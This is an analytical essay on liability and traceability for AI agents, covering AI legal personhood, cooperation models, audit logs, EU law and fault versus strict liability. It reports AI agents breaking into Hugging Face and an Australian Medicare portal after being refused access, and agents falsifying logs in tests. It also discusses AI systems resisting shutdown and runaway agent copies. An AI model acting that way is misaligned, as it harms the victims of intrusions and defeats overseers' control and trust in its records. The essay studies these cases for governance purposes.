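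The lack of a safer choice is a better objection. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but as a result it gives more false alarms. Suppose a rural clinic uses it and wrongly tells a healthy patient that they have cancer. The clinic was probably right to use the program, and blaming its doctors would be unfair. But the patient will bear the cost of the mistake unless the clinic pays. Asking the clinic or its insurer to pay needn't imply that anyone did wrong.

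In her 2024 response to a UN consultation, Bryson goes further and rejects as false the claim that liability is unclear. In her view, whoever sold the product is responsible for harm unless they can prove that the customer misused it. Deployers are liable to their own customers whether or not they can recover the money from their suppliers. This would greatly help the patient with the late scan, who would sue the clinic. The clinic, the software firm and the model developer could then settle among themselves who should reimburse whom.

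This is too confident as a description of the law everywhere. Baeyaert agrees that courts can assign liability without making AI a legal person, through product liability, strict liability (a duty to pay without proof of carelessness) or vicarious liability (under which an employer pays for harm done by an employee). However, Baeyaert notes that these doctrines often depend on a clear chain of causes and an identifiable defendant, which may be missing when many firms build and run a system.

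Brensing (2026) argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that blaming developers and operators makes sense only while they have real control, even if it is indirect. Once systems pursue goals and plan for themselves, he argues, human responsibility becomes increasingly formal, with little connection to who made the decision. That may be true, but vicarious liability has always been somewhat formal. A haulage company pays for a crash caused by its driver, even if its managers were asleep at the time, because it chose to send the lorry out and profits from the business.

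The reply therefore closes much of the gap if an identifiable person or company chose to run the system. OpenAI did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face, but it chose to launch the agents, so it is the obvious defendant.

### Personhood as a shield

In 2017 Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, argued against making AI systems legal persons. Brensing, who disagrees with them, considers theirs the most forceful statement of the worry that companies would use such legal persons to escape liability. A company would give its riskiest work to an AI system that was a legal person, and the victims would win their case against a defendant that had no money and that prison would not deter.

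Suppose a delivery company can spend €50,000 on a safety feature that removes a 10% chance of its robots causing €2 million of damage. If the company is liable, the feature saves it €200,000 on average and is worth buying. If the robots are legal persons that pay for the damage themselves from a fund of €100,000, the company can lose only the fund. The feature then saves it €10,000 on average, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

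Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners personally liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. But they do this rarely, and it works only if they can find an owner. An AI system that has run without instructions for years might not have one.

The failure of the International Tin Council shows what can go wrong with an unusual legal person. Governments set up the Council to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council ran out of money and left enormous debts. Its creditors sued the member governments, but the English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person and that its debts were its own. The creditors had to rely on a negotiated settlement.

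This objection also applies to ordinary companies, which can be shields too. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies are non-human agents with goals of their own, and the law gives them rights anyway. But the law has had centuries to develop remedies against people who abuse companies, such as banning them from serving as directors, and it would have to invent equivalents for machines. A new kind of legal person is also less necessary if a court can already order the deployer to pay.

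### Electronic persons and AI-run companies

In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special status for the most sophisticated robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The attraction is that a victim seeking compensation would have a single defendant and wouldn't have to work out which of several firms had made the mistake. But compulsory insurance, like that for cars, could achieve the same thing without making the robot a legal person.

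The resolution was not binding, and the EU did not create the status. Brensing attributes its failure to an overly broad scope, weak safeguards against abuse, opposition from industry and a lack of practical detail. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation would attribute responsibility to people or existing legal entities, which leaves no obvious place for electronic persons.

Brensing's own proposal, from May 2026, tries to avoid these problems by using ordinary company law. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets, make contracts and be sued. A human-controlled holding company would own the operating company, bear ultimate liability and be able to veto decisions or shut the system down. The operating company would keep secure logs, publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits. A breach of criminal law would automatically suspend the system's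 autonomy. Brensing reports that a pilot using a Cypriot company is under development.

He calls this a precaution, because nobody can tell whether advanced AI systems are or will become conscious. Wrongly treating them as having interests would waste money and complicate the law, but wrongly treating them as things might cause great suffering. He also thinks that autonomous systems without suitable institutions could become hostile to human interests. Since wrongly treating them as things could be the far worse mistake, he favours a limited and reversible legal status now.

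The argument about suffering fits the proposal badly. Brensing insists that his framework concerns only legal agency, not moral status, yet much of the case for acting early depends on the possibility that AI systems matter morally. If they do, a structure that lets a human switch them off at will gives them very little protection.

He replies to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that their objection applies to AI persons that replace human accountability, whereas his holding company preserves it. This is a fair reply, but it means that a company answers in law, as the responsibility rule already requires, rather than the AI system itself. A holding company can be as short of money as the operating company below it, unless the law requires capital or insurance. Legislators may also hesitate over the plan to spend half of the operating company's profits on research, legal initiatives and political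 advocacy, partly for the recognition of artificial entities.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein are less interested in compensating victims than in preventing a war between humans and AI. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, by which they mean systems at least as intelligent as people and at least as able to carry out long plans. Under present law, the owner of such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are wrong, and the system will have reason to resist. They model the conflict with these illustrative payoffs, giving the humans' payoff first:

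| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not reliably help, because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it. In their model, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves. This is possible if a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have little reason to believe that humans would keep a promise to give up so much.

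They propose rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries instead. An AI system could then trade, for example by designing a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. Both sides gain from each trade. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but neither side could enforce a single broad promise of peace, because there might be no court left after a breach.

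The model is less reassuring than it looks. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by trading peacefully (0). Peace becomes possible, but each side has to trust the other to choose it. The figure of 1,667 trades also ignores the chance that trade will end early. If each round has a probability *q* of being the last, the expected gain from trading is 3/*q*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *q* is below 0.06%. With a 0.1% chance of ending after each round, trade is worth 3,000 on average and attacking is more profitable. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for the future being worth less would generally just require more rounds, but if *q* is too high, no number of rounds is enough. (They present the numbers as schematic, so what matters is that patience and stability are necessary, not the exact threshold.)

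People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even if AI became better than people at every job. An AI whose time was extremely valuable could still gain by having humans maintain its servers. But they accept that this would fail if, say, the AI was short of energy and keeping people alive used too much of it.

Their argument about punishment is the most useful one for the responsibility rule. If a system owns property and its goals include continuing to trade, a court could deter it by fining it or barring it from certain markets. The law could then impose duties on it, such as keeping records of its use of computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the system become ungovernable, even if it hadn't harmed anyone yet.

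They admit that giving AI systems rights could backfire. A moderately powerful AI might cooperate for years, use its earnings to become far more powerful, and attack once humans could no longer hurt it or offer it anything.

Their proposal also conflicts with the ban on uncontrollable systems. If an AI system could sue anyone who deliberately destroyed it, an operator who feared a lawsuit might wait too long to stop it. Lawmakers could make an exception for emergencies, but an AI system would have less reason to trust humans if it knew they could invoke the exception whenever they liked.

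### When the defendant is missing

If AI systems don't answer for themselves, the responsibility rule requires that a human or an organisation always answer for them. This is hard to guarantee in some cases.

Suppose a businessman sets up a company with one euro of capital to run a trading agent, and the agent causes a loss of €3 million. The company is a legal person that anyone can sue, which formally satisfies the rule, but the victims get nothing. The rule must therefore require a defendant who can pay, or let victims claim from whoever controls the company. Such a company might not even need a businessman. Brensing describes a 2016 argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that autonomous systems could in theory set up limited liability companies under American law, because the requirements do not explicitly mention human agency. Another scholar, Lynn LoPucki, replied that such companies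 would help people evade responsibility.

A developer may also have gone out of business before its system does any harm. A clinic still using the system answers to the patient but can no longer recover anything from the developer, which gives clinics a reason to ask whether their suppliers are insured. The problem is worse if the deployer has also gone out of business and an agent keeps running on a server that a bankrupt firm paid for in advance. According to Brensing, researchers at Google DeepMind call a system whose principal has disappeared an "orphan AI". The company that owns the server could answer for anything the agent does after the company has been warned, but probably not for what happened before. A government could set up a public fund to cover the rest as a last resort, so that there would always be an organisation that pays. But a developer that knew taxpayers would cover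 the damage would have less reason to prevent it.

Open-weight models raise a different problem, because too many people may share responsibility and most of them may be impossible to find. Suppose a company publishes a model for free, a stranger removes its safeguards and uploads the new version, and a fraudster in a third country uses it to empty people's bank accounts. The fraudster should be held responsible, and perhaps the stranger too, but the victims may never learn who they are. Bryson's rule about sellers doesn't clearly apply, since nobody sold anything. If the original developer had to pay for whatever strangers did with its model, few companies would publish one, and the responsibility rule would come close to a ban on open weights. But some victims would have no defendant they could find if the developer never had to pay.

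One compromise would hold the developer responsible for dangers that it should have foreseen and could have reduced before publishing the model, and would treat anyone who substantially changes the model as its developer. The EU AI Act similarly transfers its regulatory duties for high-risk systems to whoever substantially modifies one. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it does not help the victim of an anonymous fraudster if the developer took reasonable care. If lawmakers want somebody to answer in every case, they have to make either the careful developer or a public fund pay.

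Agents that hire other agents can produce very long chains. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent hires three agents from other firms to compare prices, each of these hires three more, and so on for four levels. That makes 120 hired agents, none of them chosen by the wholesaler. If one breaks into a supplier's computer to read its price list, the supplier could have to pursue claims against dozens of firms, each blaming the next.

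The simplest solution is to let the supplier claim from any firm whose agent hired the one that broke in, directly or through others. The supplier could then always claim from the wholesaler, even if the agent that broke in has no owner. The wholesaler could try to recover the money from firms further down the chain. This could be harsh on a small business, but unlike the supplier, the business could forbid its agent to subcontract or let it hire only agents whose deployers carry insurance.

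### Paying compensation and being at fault

Several of these answers would make someone who did nothing wrong pay. This is unjust only if having to pay is a form of blame. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. His premise about control is very plausible for blame and punishment, but much less so for compensation, which legal systems often require from people who took every reasonable precaution. He himself notes that society uses taxation and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

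In civil cases, the traceability proposal requires identifying a person or organisation that must compensate the victim, but does not require finding anyone at fault. It can therefore work even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for the robot dog's gallop. If it required a culprit for every harm, it would fail whenever everyone had been careful, or courts would be tempted to blame someone who had done nothing wrong.

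Compensation alone has limits. A rich company might treat the payments as a business expense and keep running a dangerous system. The patient whose cancer spread may also want an explanation and an apology, which an insurer's cheque does not provide. Lawmakers can add penalties for people who were reckless or hid what they knew, but some accidents will involve no such fault, so nobody can be punished for them.

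To prove that someone at OpenAI was at fault for the July intrusion, a lawyer would need to know what the on-call staff understood when they let the tests continue. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to show that the agents were OpenAI's and that they caused the damage, although even OpenAI did not make that connection at first.

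## Tracing harm to a responsible actor

At first, Hugging Face had nobody to sue for the July intrusion because no one had worked out whose agents were behind it. Any liability rule depends on the victim being able to find the right defendant.

People who want to make it easier to trace harm to a responsible actor usually ask for more transparency, but they use the word to mean at least four things: explaining a decision, keeping logs, disclosing risks, and revealing who is in charge of a system.

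### Four kinds of transparency

Suppose the patient whose scan came three months late gets all four. The explanation might be that the appointment system gave the scan a low priority because the referral letter didn't mention a lump. Knowing this could help the clinic avoid repeating the mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic, the software firm or the model's developer should pay.

Logs are much better for tracing who is responsible. The software firm has a good defence if they show that someone at the clinic changed the priority settings on 3 March, and the clinic has one if they show that the firm changed them in an overnight update.

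Risk disclosures help establish what each company knew beforehand. If the developer had published a warning that its model often misjudges urgency, a court might find the clinic careless for relying on the model. But the warning would predate the accident, so it couldn't describe what happened to this patient. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, told the UN that nine organisations filed 25 reports in 2025, in the first round of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary disclosure scheme.

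Revealing who is in charge means giving the patient the legal name of the company behind each product and an address where a court can reach it. This works best together with logs. The patient needs the company's name to use a log that identifies the responsible agent only as "agent 7", and needs the log because the three companies would otherwise blame each other.

Even together, all four provide only information. The *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), treats transparency as an obligation to inform and accountability as a legal relationship in which states and companies answer for harm.

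Official texts add to the confusion. In Geneva, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, described his firm's attempt to build an AI model to match the rules in one text to those in another. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, he said that in ISO, the international standards body, transparency means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU AI Act it means being able to provide sufficient evidence, including system logs.

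His contrast is a little too neat. The AI Act's preamble describes transparency as covering both traceability and explainability, but the Act puts its logging duties and its transparency duties in separate articles. ISO's vocabulary for AI defines transparency broadly, as making appropriate information about a system available to the people concerned. Still, if a treaty simply required "transparency", one government could ask companies for explanations and another for logs, and the patient would have a much better chance in the second country. A responsibility rule should therefore list the records it requires.

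### The records of one agent task

Suppose the wholesaler tells the purchasing agent to restock olive oil for no more than €5,000, and the agent spends €50,000. An investigator who wants to know who should bear the loss needs six records:

1. **The model version.** Developers update their models often, so today's version may respect spending limits even if last month's didn't. This record should include the settings and the software around the model.
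2. **The deployer.** This is the legal name of the business that put the agent to use, and a username is no substitute.
3. **The user's instruction**, with the time and the person who gave it. If an employee typed "€50,000" by mistake, the agent did nothing wrong.
4. **The permissions.** These cover which accounts the agent could use, how much it could spend, who allowed this and until when. If the owner set a limit in the payment software and the software let a larger sum through, the wholesaler may have a claim against the software's maker.
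5. **The actions**, including failed ones. If the bank refused a large order and the agent then split it into ten small ones, that is more worrying than one large order. This record should also show whether the agent started a copy of itself.
6. **The outside services called**, with what the agent sent to each and what it got back. Perhaps a price-comparison service listed cases of oil at €10 when they cost €100, and the agent ordered 500 of them.

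In that last case, the first five records would suggest that the agent had ignored its limit. Only the sixth would show that it had used a wrong price, at which 500 cases cost exactly €5,000.

Different companies hold these records. The developer knows the model version, the wholesaler has the instruction, and the price service knows what it quoted. An investigator can join them up only if every record carries the same task number and a reliable time. If each record has a 95% chance of surviving, all six survive about 74% of the time. If four firms each have to supply six records, the chance that all 24 survive is only 29%. (This is a rough guide, because not every gap matters and a firm that has lost one record has often lost others.)

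Most of these records cannot be added after an accident. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, told the Geneva session that decisions such as holding a parcel must be traceable, with humans clearly accountable for them, and that companies must design systems this way from the start.

The agent should not be able to edit the records, because it might falsify them, as METR found in OpenAI's July tests. A common safeguard is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine, along with a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous entry, so that anyone checking the log can detect later changes.

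### Agent identity, delegation and revocation

Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, co-chaired the session at which Ahmed spoke, according to eTrade for all. She asked that AI agents acting for people across many platforms have verifiable identity, traceable delegation, effective revocation, permissions that software can read, and actions that auditors can check.

An agent's identity would work a bit like a number plate. The wholesaler would register the agent and receive a digital certificate that a supplier's computer could check. The certificate would give the supplier the name of a company to complain to, but it wouldn't prove that the agent is well behaved.

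In traceable delegation, anyone who passes on authority signs a record that refers to the previous one. For example, the owner signs a permission for the purchasing agent to spend €5,000 by Friday. If that agent hires another to compare prices, it signs a narrower permission to read price lists but not spend money. No agent can pass on more authority than it has. A supplier can follow the signatures back to the wholesaler, even through the 120 hired agents in the earlier example.

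Revocation lets the wholesaler cancel the purchasing agent's certificate and every permission that depends on it. This might have solved much of the wholesaler's original problem, because suppliers and the bank would have refused the runaway copy's orders. But the copy would still have been running, and revocation works only with services that check certificates, so it doesn't stop an agent that breaks in.

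A speaker from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, told the session that workable tools exist for giving agents traceable identities, but that how to govern groups of agents is still an open research question. Another speaker discussed the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Its designers did not get the authorisation rules right at first and had to add them later.

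*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a "legal attribution gap" that these tools leave open. A protocol can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the permission had the authority to do so. For example, a trainee with no authority to spend the wholesaler's money could give an agent the company's payment password, and every technical check would still succeed.

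Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each AI system to a legal person, with legal terms that software checks before each action the system takes. They think organisations should admit only registered agents. They are promoting their own design, and they list practical testing as an open question. A registry also can't do much about fraudsters who don't register.

Sometimes harm can be traced to a responsible actor without a registry. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada unsuccessfully argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The customer could easily identify the defendant because the chatbot was on the airline's website.

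### EU rules on logs and evidence

The European Union comes closest to requiring such records by law. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Its provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants and AI in many medical devices.

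The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The wholesaler's purchasing agent would not be high-risk. The clinic's appointment system might be high-risk if it sorted emergency patients or counted as a medical device, but probably not otherwise.

Six months is also rather short. The patient might not learn for a year that the delay had let the cancer spread, and by then the clinic might have lawfully deleted the logs, unless medical record rules required it to keep them.

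The revised Product Liability Directive deals with evidence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for harm from defective products. The patient could sue the software firm, and perhaps the model developer as the maker of a component:

1. The patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the referral letter, the date of the scan and the diagnosis.
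2. The court can then order the firm to disclose relevant evidence that it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the firm doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.
4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.
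5. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is so complex, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows them to be likely.

The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It only has to disclose evidence that it has, which could reward a firm for keeping poor records. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by treating a product that lacks legally required logging as one that breaks mandatory safety rules. But the AI Act won't require logging until December 2027, so for about a year the patient would have to rely on another law that requires it.

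The directive also leaves out many victims. Businesses and public bodies can't claim, so the wholesaler couldn't recover the cost of the olive oil. People can claim only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. The patient couldn't use the directive against the clinic, because the clinic didn't make the product.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled some of these gaps. Companies as well as people could have asked courts for evidence about high-risk systems, and careless deployers as well as developers could have faced a presumption of causation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

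### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took almost three months to tell the government. OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to research public spending per person on skin-condition medicines in Victorian communities, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused it some information, the agent decided to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

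The agent got in on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved public and non-public files. The portal holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing earlier tests after the Hugging Face incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September, a week before the government received formal notice. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon.

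The table uses Australian dates, which make the gap between access and notice 83 days.

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From access (19 June) to OpenAI's internal record (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days | Checking the logs sooner |
| From that record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | At least 29 days | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to Services Australia's confirmation of the flaw (15 September) | 5 days | A dedicated contact for urgent reports |
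| From confirmation to notice to the prime minister's office (19 September) | 4 days | A rule on whom to tell |

Only the first delay had much to do with records, and OpenAI evidently had the records, because its staff used them to reconstruct the breach two months later. They had to search billions of agent runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data, occupies around 7,000 specialised chips and costs over $500,000 a day. Recording more would have made the search longer. A program that raised an alert whenever a website refused an agent and the agent got the data another way might have found the breach in June.

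OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the second delay to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone, and that its response "was not good enough". A reporting deadline would have helped more here than another log. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days and the most severe within two (Fortune, 2026). If a minor breach like this one counted as serious, a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. Australia had no such deadline, and disclosure is still entirely up to the companies, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

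Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. Victims can't ask a court for a company's logs if they don't know they were harmed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

If agents had to identify themselves, the portal's log might have contained OpenAI's name from the agent's first ordinary request. Services Australia would still have had to notice the intrusion, but it could then have contacted the company immediately. Checks on delegation and revocation would probably not have stopped the agent, because it made the server carry out instructions through a public interface without using an account or password.

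Better records might have made the notice more accurate. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. Eight days later, officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister that rated the breach as low impact. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A News reports that by then the company was saying the agent had accessed credentials and internal files. OpenAI may have learned more in between, or meant different things by the same words. If the first email had included a complete list of the files the agent had opened, Services Australia could have checked for itself.

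No record would have changed the legal outcome. Once OpenAI had sent the email, nobody disputed whose agent it was. The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to Head Topics, the breach did not violate any current law.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory incident reports with a deadline. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, which should make them less likely to hide incidents. The government will also consider a new offence of failure to prevent. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, this would apply when a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the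 harm. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

Under an offence like that, the most useful evidence might be about what people knew and decided. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. To prove that, California's lawyers will need this kind of evidence about OpenAI's staff, which an agent's log won't contain.

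### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A full log of what an agent did for somebody can be as revealing as a diary. If a woman asks an agent to find her a divorce lawyer and a flat that her violent husband doesn't know about, her instruction is one of the six records. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation, gave a similar warning in Geneva about standards for recording how much of a picture or video was made by AI. He wants designers to build these standards around privacy and human rights so that they can't become "surveillance infrastructure".

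Drafters could reduce the danger by separating the responsible company's name from the content of instructions. An agent's certificate could name the company that answers for it and leave out the customer. The deployer could keep the instruction encrypted and give outsiders only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that a court could later open the original and check that nobody had changed it. Any limit on how long companies keep logs would still involve a tradeoff. Five years would protect the patient much better than six months, but it would expose everyone else's appointments for ten times as long.

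Developers have a stronger trade-secret objection to providing explanations than to providing logs. To explain why a model gave a scan a low priority, a developer might have to reveal how it trained the model, but the date of a settings change would be of little use to a competitor. The instructions a software firm writes for its model are a harder case, because they may be a large part of what it sells. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts must take trade secrets into account when they order disclosure and can take steps to keep the evidence confidential.

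Storing the records of a small firm's agent should cost very little. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, with five kilobytes of records for each, produces less than two gigabytes a year. Reading the records costs more, as OpenAI's review shows, and so does working out what each country requires. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the Geneva session that fragmented rules make compliance more burdensome, especially for small firms. The OECD warned that inconsistent approaches may slow the spread of useful AI, particularly among small firms.

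A law could spare the wholesaler most of this work by requiring the software supplier to build logging into its product. It could also set lighter requirements for an agent that only suggests purchases than for one that can pay for them.

### Records that don't prove the cause

Even complete records can identify an organization without proving that it caused the harm. For example, logs might show that a clinic changed an AI system's settings a week before the system delayed a scan, but the system might have delayed the scan under the old settings too.

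An expert can test whether the clinic's settings caused the delay by running the case again, but only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model and the original input is still available. Suppose the system delays the scan in 60 of 100 runs with the clinic's settings and in 6 of 100 with the original ones. About nine in ten of the delays under the clinic's settings would then be due to the change, which is strong evidence against the clinic.

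The test still wouldn't show that the delay made the patient's cancer worse. The cancer might have spread even if the scan had been on time, and a doctor would have to estimate how fast the tumour was growing. The directive's presumptions might help the patient prove causation in a claim against the software firm. But this evidence points to the clinic, which the directive doesn't cover, so the patient would have to prove it under national law.

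## Liability across borders and for harms too large to pay

A victim who proves which company caused the harm can still go uncompensated. The company may not have enough money, or it may keep its money in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. Both problems are worst for the largest AI harms. Companies' inability to pay is a main reason some people want bans or licences as well as liability.

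### Fault and strict liability compared

Under fault liability, or negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, while under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, notes that fault is the dominant rule and that courts mostly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, puts developing frontier AI in the same category as blasting with dynamite.

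Suppose a developer's agent might cause €10 million of damage to strangers, and the developer can choose how closely to monitor it:

| Monitoring | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 10% | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Basic | €200,000 | 4% | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Intensive | €600,000 | 2% | €200,000 | €800,000 |

Basic monitoring has the lowest total. Under strict liability the developer bears that total, so it chooses basic monitoring. Under fault liability, if courts treat basic monitoring as the standard, the developer spends €200,000 and owes nothing after an accident, so it also chooses basic monitoring.

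But under fault liability the victims bear the remaining €400,000 of expected harm, so the developer may run an agent whose total costs exceed its benefits. Suppose the agent earns €500,000 before these costs and benefits nobody else. Under fault liability the developer makes €300,000, but society loses €100,000. Under strict liability the developer would lose that €100,000 itself, so it would not run the agent.

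Strict liability also gives developers a reason to research better safety measures. A new monitor that cost no more than the basic one and cut the chance of an accident to 1% would save €300,000 for a developer that pays for every accident, but nothing for one that escapes liability by meeting the legal standard. This incentive matters a lot to Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he points out that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, so requiring only established good practice is not enough.

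### When liability works better than rules set in advance

Safety rules and licences apply before anyone is hurt, whereas liability applies afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compares the two approaches on four conditions:

- **Who knows more about the risk.** Liability lets companies choose their own precautions, which is an advantage if they know more than the regulator.
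- **Whether the company could pay for all the harm.** If it couldn't, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
- **Whether victims would sue.** A company that expects to escape a lawsuit also has too little reason to be careful.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts have nothing to do until somebody is harmed, but inspectors must also check companies that never have an accident.

Liability works well for the wholesaler's €50,000 olive oil order. The software firm understands its product better than any regulator could and can probably afford the loss, and the wholesaler knows that it has lost money and who supplied the software.

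The breach of Australia's Medicare portal meets the third condition poorly, because the government might never have found out about it. A court could account for undetected breaches by raising damages. If only one breach in four is discovered, awarding four times the harm makes a company's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. That works only if the company can afford the larger sum, and a legal duty to report breaches seems a more direct solution.

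A catastrophe fits the second condition poorly, and perhaps the third as well, because there may be no working court to sue in. The condition about knowledge gives less guidance, since developers know more than regulators about their own systems but neither can say precisely how likely a catastrophe is. Cost doesn't settle the matter either. Most of the time nobody sues and liability costs little, but lawsuits are expensive. Estimates that Shavell cites suggest that lawyers, courts and the parties' own time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

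*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, since regulators don't know enough about risks and companies sometimes can't pay for the harm they cause or are never sued.

### A company that cannot pay

Suppose an AI company has assets of $50 billion and wants to deploy a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it has, so even under strict liability its expected payment is at most 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion.

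A precaution costing $2 billion would halve the risk, reducing the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion. It would be worth $5 billion to society but only $0.25 billion to the company, so the company wouldn't buy it if it considered only its own liability.

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

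In the AI example, the precaution would pay for itself under strict liability only if the company had more than $400 billion. Under fault liability, $200 billion would be enough if courts required the precaution, because taking it would end the company's liability altogether, whereas under strict liability it only halves the chance of having to pay. A company with $50 billion would skip the precaution under either rule. Shavell also finds an advantage for the fault rule in his model, where care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking in a model where care costs money, so the advantage may not be general.

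The company also has a reason to deploy the system when it shouldn't. Without the precaution, it gains from deployment whenever it expects to earn more than $0.5 billion, even though the expected harm is $10 billion.

Some people conclude from this that liability can't deal with the worst cases. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, to whom Weil was replying, see liability mostly as a stopgap until governments introduce proper regulation. A regulator can demand the $2 billion precaution however little money the company has. If it issues licences, it can also refuse a project that isn't worth the remaining risk. With the precaution, this project costs society $7 billion ($2 billion for the precaution and $5 billion of expected harm), so a licence makes sense only if the benefits exceed that. An outright ban is easier to defend if nobody can estimate the risk or identify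 a precaution that works.

A regulator needs roughly accurate estimates, though. If it believed the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%, it would value the precaution at $0.5 billion and wouldn't require it.

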